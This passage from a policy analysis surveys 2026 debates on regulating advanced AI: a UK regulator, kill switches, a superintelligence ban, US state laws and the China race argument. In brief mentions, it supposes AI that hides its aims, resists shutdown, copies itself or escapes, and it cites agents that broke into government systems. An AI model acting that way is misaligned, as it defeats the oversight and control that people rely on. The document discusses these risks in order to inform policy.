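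Ritchie wants a new regulator that would hold developers to the promises they made in Seoul, including testing before release. Existing rules on how AI is used often put the burden on the wrong company. A thousand British businesses might build customer service tools on the same model, but none of them could do much to make the model harder to jailbreak. Its developer could do that once for all of them. Britain regulates both the use and the design of cars, with rules for drivers and compulsory seat belts.

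Ritchie also expects voluntary testing to work less well as models become more dangerous. At present, companies get free testing from AISI, whose published evaluation of Mythos drew as much attention to the model's abilities as to its risks. But if AISI warned a company about a serious flaw and the company released the model anyway, people harmed by the model could use the warning in a negligence claim. The company's lawyers might therefore prefer that AISI had never tested the model. This argument is good because it applies even to a fairly responsible company.

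The proposal's weak point is the vagueness of the Seoul commitments. They let each company decide how much risk is too much, so a law that only enforced them would leave Britain roughly where the EU already is with its Code of Practice. They also contain little about timing. According to PauseAI UK (2026), Time confirmed that Google DeepMind had not given AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, yet Google maintained that it had kept its promises. A regulator would have to set the missing deadlines itself.

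Commentators who want a regulator disagree about whether it should be AISI. ControlAI, a campaign group concerned with the risk of human extinction, has proposed turning AISI into a regulator with power to enforce safety standards. Ritchie would keep the regulator separate from AISI and strictly limit what the two share. Ritchie notes that companies already trust AISI not to pass their secrets to the competition and communications regulators.

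Ritchie also cites polls in which 89% of the British public wanted an independent AI regulator and 85% wanted stronger laws. Even among the people most hopeful about AI, 79% wanted stronger laws. These are large majorities, but people give up nothing by telling a pollster that they want stronger laws. They might answer differently if the question mentioned a longer wait for new models, which ministers fear stronger laws would cause.

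PauseAI UK has asked Parliament for some smaller changes. In evidence on the cybersecurity bill in January 2026, it pointed out that the bill would classify incidents by their effects, such as how many people lost service and for how long. Suppose an AI system that balances the load on an electricity network makes a strange mistake and a few hundred homes lose power for ten minutes. The operator might not have to report it, and AISI might never learn about the fault, even if a water company uses the same system. PauseAI UK wanted operators to report new kinds of AI failure even when the damage was small, and AISI to receive the technical details within 72 hours.

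PauseAI UK considered safe shutdown even more important. Switching off a compromised AI system may also cut off the electricity or water it helps to supply, which gives the operator a reason to leave it running. The group wanted operators to have a working off switch and a backup before a crisis. This is one of the more practical ideas in the debate, and it would be worth having even if human hackers were the only threat.

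The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers it would need in an AI emergency and that the voluntary safeguards were "imperfect and fragile", according to a summary by Whittaker, a lawyer. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, later proposed a power to shut down data centres as a "vital safety net" against a runaway system, Kelly reported. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who worked with ControlAI on an earlier version of this "kill switch", wrote for PoliticsHome that such a power was necessary but would not solve the problem of AI smarter than the people trying to control it.

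### The campaign for a ban

Sobel has therefore also introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, drafted by ControlAI. Des Browne, the former defence secretary, draws on his work on nuclear weapons to support a ban. He argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that AISI's voluntary tests could not protect Britain if anyone built a superintelligent system. He thinks such a system, unlike a nuclear weapon, could copy itself and resist being switched off. He wants Britain to ban the technology at home and then build a coalition of countries to ban it everywhere.

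The campaign has a good deal of support in Parliament. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 125 British lawmakers backed ControlAI's call to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham in September to support Sobel's bill, but that the government said a ban was not the right approach. The bill will almost certainly fail without the government's help since, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

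A ban also needs a workable definition. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes one covering AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The agents that broke into government systems in 2026 arguably came close to meeting the first two criteria but not the third. An inspector would have to predict from a half-trained model whether the finished one would meet all three, and AISI's tests can't reliably predict this. A limit on computing power would be easier to check but would probably catch harmless models too.

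Former employees of the AI companies made the risk sound more immediate when they gave evidence to MPs on 13 October. In *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, Koopman (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, called the industry's tolerance for risk "catastrophically high". Kokotajlo said he had felt pressure to soften his public statements and that OpenAI had blocked publication of some internal research and forecasts. Steven Adler, also formerly a researcher at OpenAI, described resistance to calling the technology dangerous. Both men left in 2024, and Adler acknowledged that the culture may have changed since, so their evidence is more useful as a reason for outside checks than as a description of OpenAI today.

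The chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that officials admitted at the same hearing that the government had not decided how or when to act. IT Pro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns* reported that the AI minister had told Reuters he would look at compulsory testing if it became the right tool. Two months after the hearing, the business secretary ruled it out.

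### American state laws: a start, or too little?

Safety advocates once hoped for much more from California. In August 2024 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers to warn of human extinction, signed a letter that called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, which contains much less.

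Many advocates supported SB 53 anyway. Encode, a group founded by students, co-sponsored it, and Anthropic endorsed it while saying it would prefer a federal law. They supported it partly because outsiders knew very little about what the companies were doing. In October 2024 Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who later helped to write Trump's AI Action Plan, jointly proposed that developers disclose their models' abilities and goals, publish their safety arguments and protect whistleblowers. They disagreed about how dangerous AI was, but both thought the public should know more about it. SB 53 includes some of the measures they proposed.

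A briefing for British politicians by PauseAI UK and other critics was more critical of the state laws, because the fines are small and no state can halt a release. Both points are correct, but a published safety plan can still matter. If a company breaks its plan, employees and journalists can now cite a breach of legal duty, which the parliamentarians who complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do.

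Safety advocates and some companies both opposed attempts to override these laws. Encode campaigned against the ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times and argued for a national transparency standard instead. Many safety advocates would accept a strong enough federal law in place of fifty state laws, but the moratorium set no federal rules for AI.

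### Did they welcome the action against Anthropic?

The June 2026 intervention showed that the American government could stop the sale of an advanced model within hours. AI Futures had argued that only a company's home government could fully enforce rules on it, and the intervention was a clear example. But people who want the government to have this power usually also want to know when it will be used.

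Several critics would therefore keep the power but change how it works. Conner and Rasser, whose proposals come more from American policy debates than from the AI safety community, both want legal limits on emergency restrictions. Researchers at IAPS wanted federal testing to cover more dangers than hacking. Ritchie criticised the decisions from a British perspective. Anthropic's executives chose which organisations would get Mythos, and American officials then decided that foreigners could not use Fable. British voters and their government could not influence either decision.

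The episode could also make safety testing harder. After Amazon's researchers reported a flaw in Fable's safeguards, Anthropic lost its main product for 18 days. Another company that found a similar flaw in a partner's model might now decide not to report it. Published rules would at least let it judge whether a report would lead to a repair or a ban.

In September the White House used its informal influence to reduce outside testing by asking the companies to keep new models from AISI. Anyone who mainly wants as many competent people as possible to examine dangerous models has good reason to dislike that. The pressure a government can use to block a release on safety grounds can evidently also be used to block safety tests.

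### Would regulation lose the race with China?

The simplest version of this argument is that Western rules would slow the West while China carried on. ConservativeHome (2023) used it against both a pause and international rules, which it called "inevitable non-starters" because of Beijing. The Trump administration makes a similar case for light regulation at home.

Some people who take catastrophic risks seriously have made a more careful argument for winning the AI race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the United States needs a comfortable lead so that its developers have time for safety work. In his view, if China were only two months behind, an American developer that found a serious problem in its model would feel it had no time to fix it.

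How much a rule would reduce a country's lead in AI depends on whether it delays releases or training. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of China's and a law requires a 30-day review before each release. Customers would wait up to a month longer for a model, but the developer could use that month to train the next one, so its technical lead would hardly change. If instead the Americans alone paused training for a year and China kept up its pace, the Americans would end up six months behind. China might slow down too, since its developers learn partly from American models. The race argument is therefore a weak objection to outside testing and incident reporting, but a strong one to a pause by one country.

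Hall and the Cambridge computer scientist Neil Lawrence reject the idea of a race, at least for Britain. Lawrence told MPs that a race has one winner and that by joining one Britain would chase goals that did little for its own citizens, according to the Business and Trade Committee's transcript. Hall said China was backing the United Nations' work on AI governance while the United States opposed regulation, though she accepted that China was using AI for military purposes. China's support for talks at the UN is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that China would accept limits on its own developers.

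Browne argues that nobody can win a race to build something nobody can control, so no government has an interest in finishing it. *AI 2027* illustrates the same idea. In one of its two endings, an American company presses on because China is close behind, even though its system shows signs of misalignment, and the AI later kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control. A scenario can't show how likely either outcome is, but it shows why a lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to use it up by slowing down.

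Britain is not going to win the race, so the argument takes a different form there. Some people say it should remove every barrier and take the best American models, because a British rule won't stop a pandemic that began with somebody else's AI, and a powerful model might help find a cure. Ritchie thinks this works only where defence is easier than attack. That may sometimes be true of software, since a company can use AI to find and repair flaws before hackers use them. In biology, attack is probably easier, because an attacker can keep trying until a virus works, while a vaccine has to reach people quickly. Ritchie adds that British rules can still prevent plenty of other harms. For example, Britain can refuse to allow a model that is too easily drawn into sexual conversations with children, whatever the United States decides.

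A treaty would address the race argument better than national laws could, provided each side could check that the other was complying. This may be harder than counting missiles, because a data centre training a forbidden model could look much like one running a chatbot. Cavanaugh and Camilleri list verification among the neglected problems AISI could work on. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but only if it wins the support of both the United States and China.

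### Why they distrust rules that companies support

Safety advocates sometimes support rules that companies like, as they did with SB 53, but they called Anthropic's draft federal bill weak. Its requirement that a catastrophe be imminent is a particular problem for people worried about loss of control, because a model that was hiding its aims might show no sign of danger until it was too late to go to court.

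A safety group made a similar complaint about the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, saying it lacked teeth, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the document on 9 November 2026. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The document contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

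"Where appropriate" is a familiar loophole. A company could sign the call, decide that testing its next model was inappropriate, and still say it had kept its word. The call also has few signatories. Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but neither Google nor Meta signed the Paris Call. The American and Chinese governments did not join either. The shared warnings could still be useful, because a company that hears how a competitor's agent escaped can check its own systems for the same weakness.

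In PauseAI UK's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), an open letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti calls safety commitments without transparency "meaningless". That is a little too strong, since the letter's signatories could cite the Seoul commitments against Google, although they could not make it comply.

### Where they agree and where they split

Commentators with very different long-term goals support some of the same measures now. Nearly all want outsiders to test advanced models and developers to report serious incidents, and most want a public body to be able to halt a dangerous model. They disagree about which body that should be and whether these measures would be enough.

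| | Who should have power to act? | What else do they want? |
|---|---|---|
| Ritchie | A new British regulator, separate from AISI | International cooperation, with Britain acting first |
| ControlAI | AISI as a regulator, and ministers in an emergency | A ban on superintelligence |
| PauseAI UK | Operators of essential services, who should be able to shut down their own AI | A pause in the development of the most powerful models |
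| Browne | Governments, through a ban at home | A coalition of countries that extends the ban worldwide |
| Rasser | An independent American agency | Responses that match the size of the threat |

Much of the disagreement comes from how much commentators trust testing. Someone who thinks testers can usually spot a dangerous model will want better tests and a regulator who can act on the results. Browne and ControlAI think nobody could control a superintelligent system, so a test that detected one might come too late. They see a national testing law as, at best, a way to gain time.

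They also differ over what a country should do alone. Ritchie thinks a British law would show that Britain is serious and give it more to offer in later negotiations. A government that waits for a treaty avoids the disadvantages of acting first, but if the talks fail, it will have no regulator and little practical experience. On the other hand, ministers could pass a national law, declare the problem solved and lose interest in a treaty. That seems a smaller risk in Britain at the moment, since ministers have promised to pursue an international agreement and have not yet proposed a general law on advanced models.
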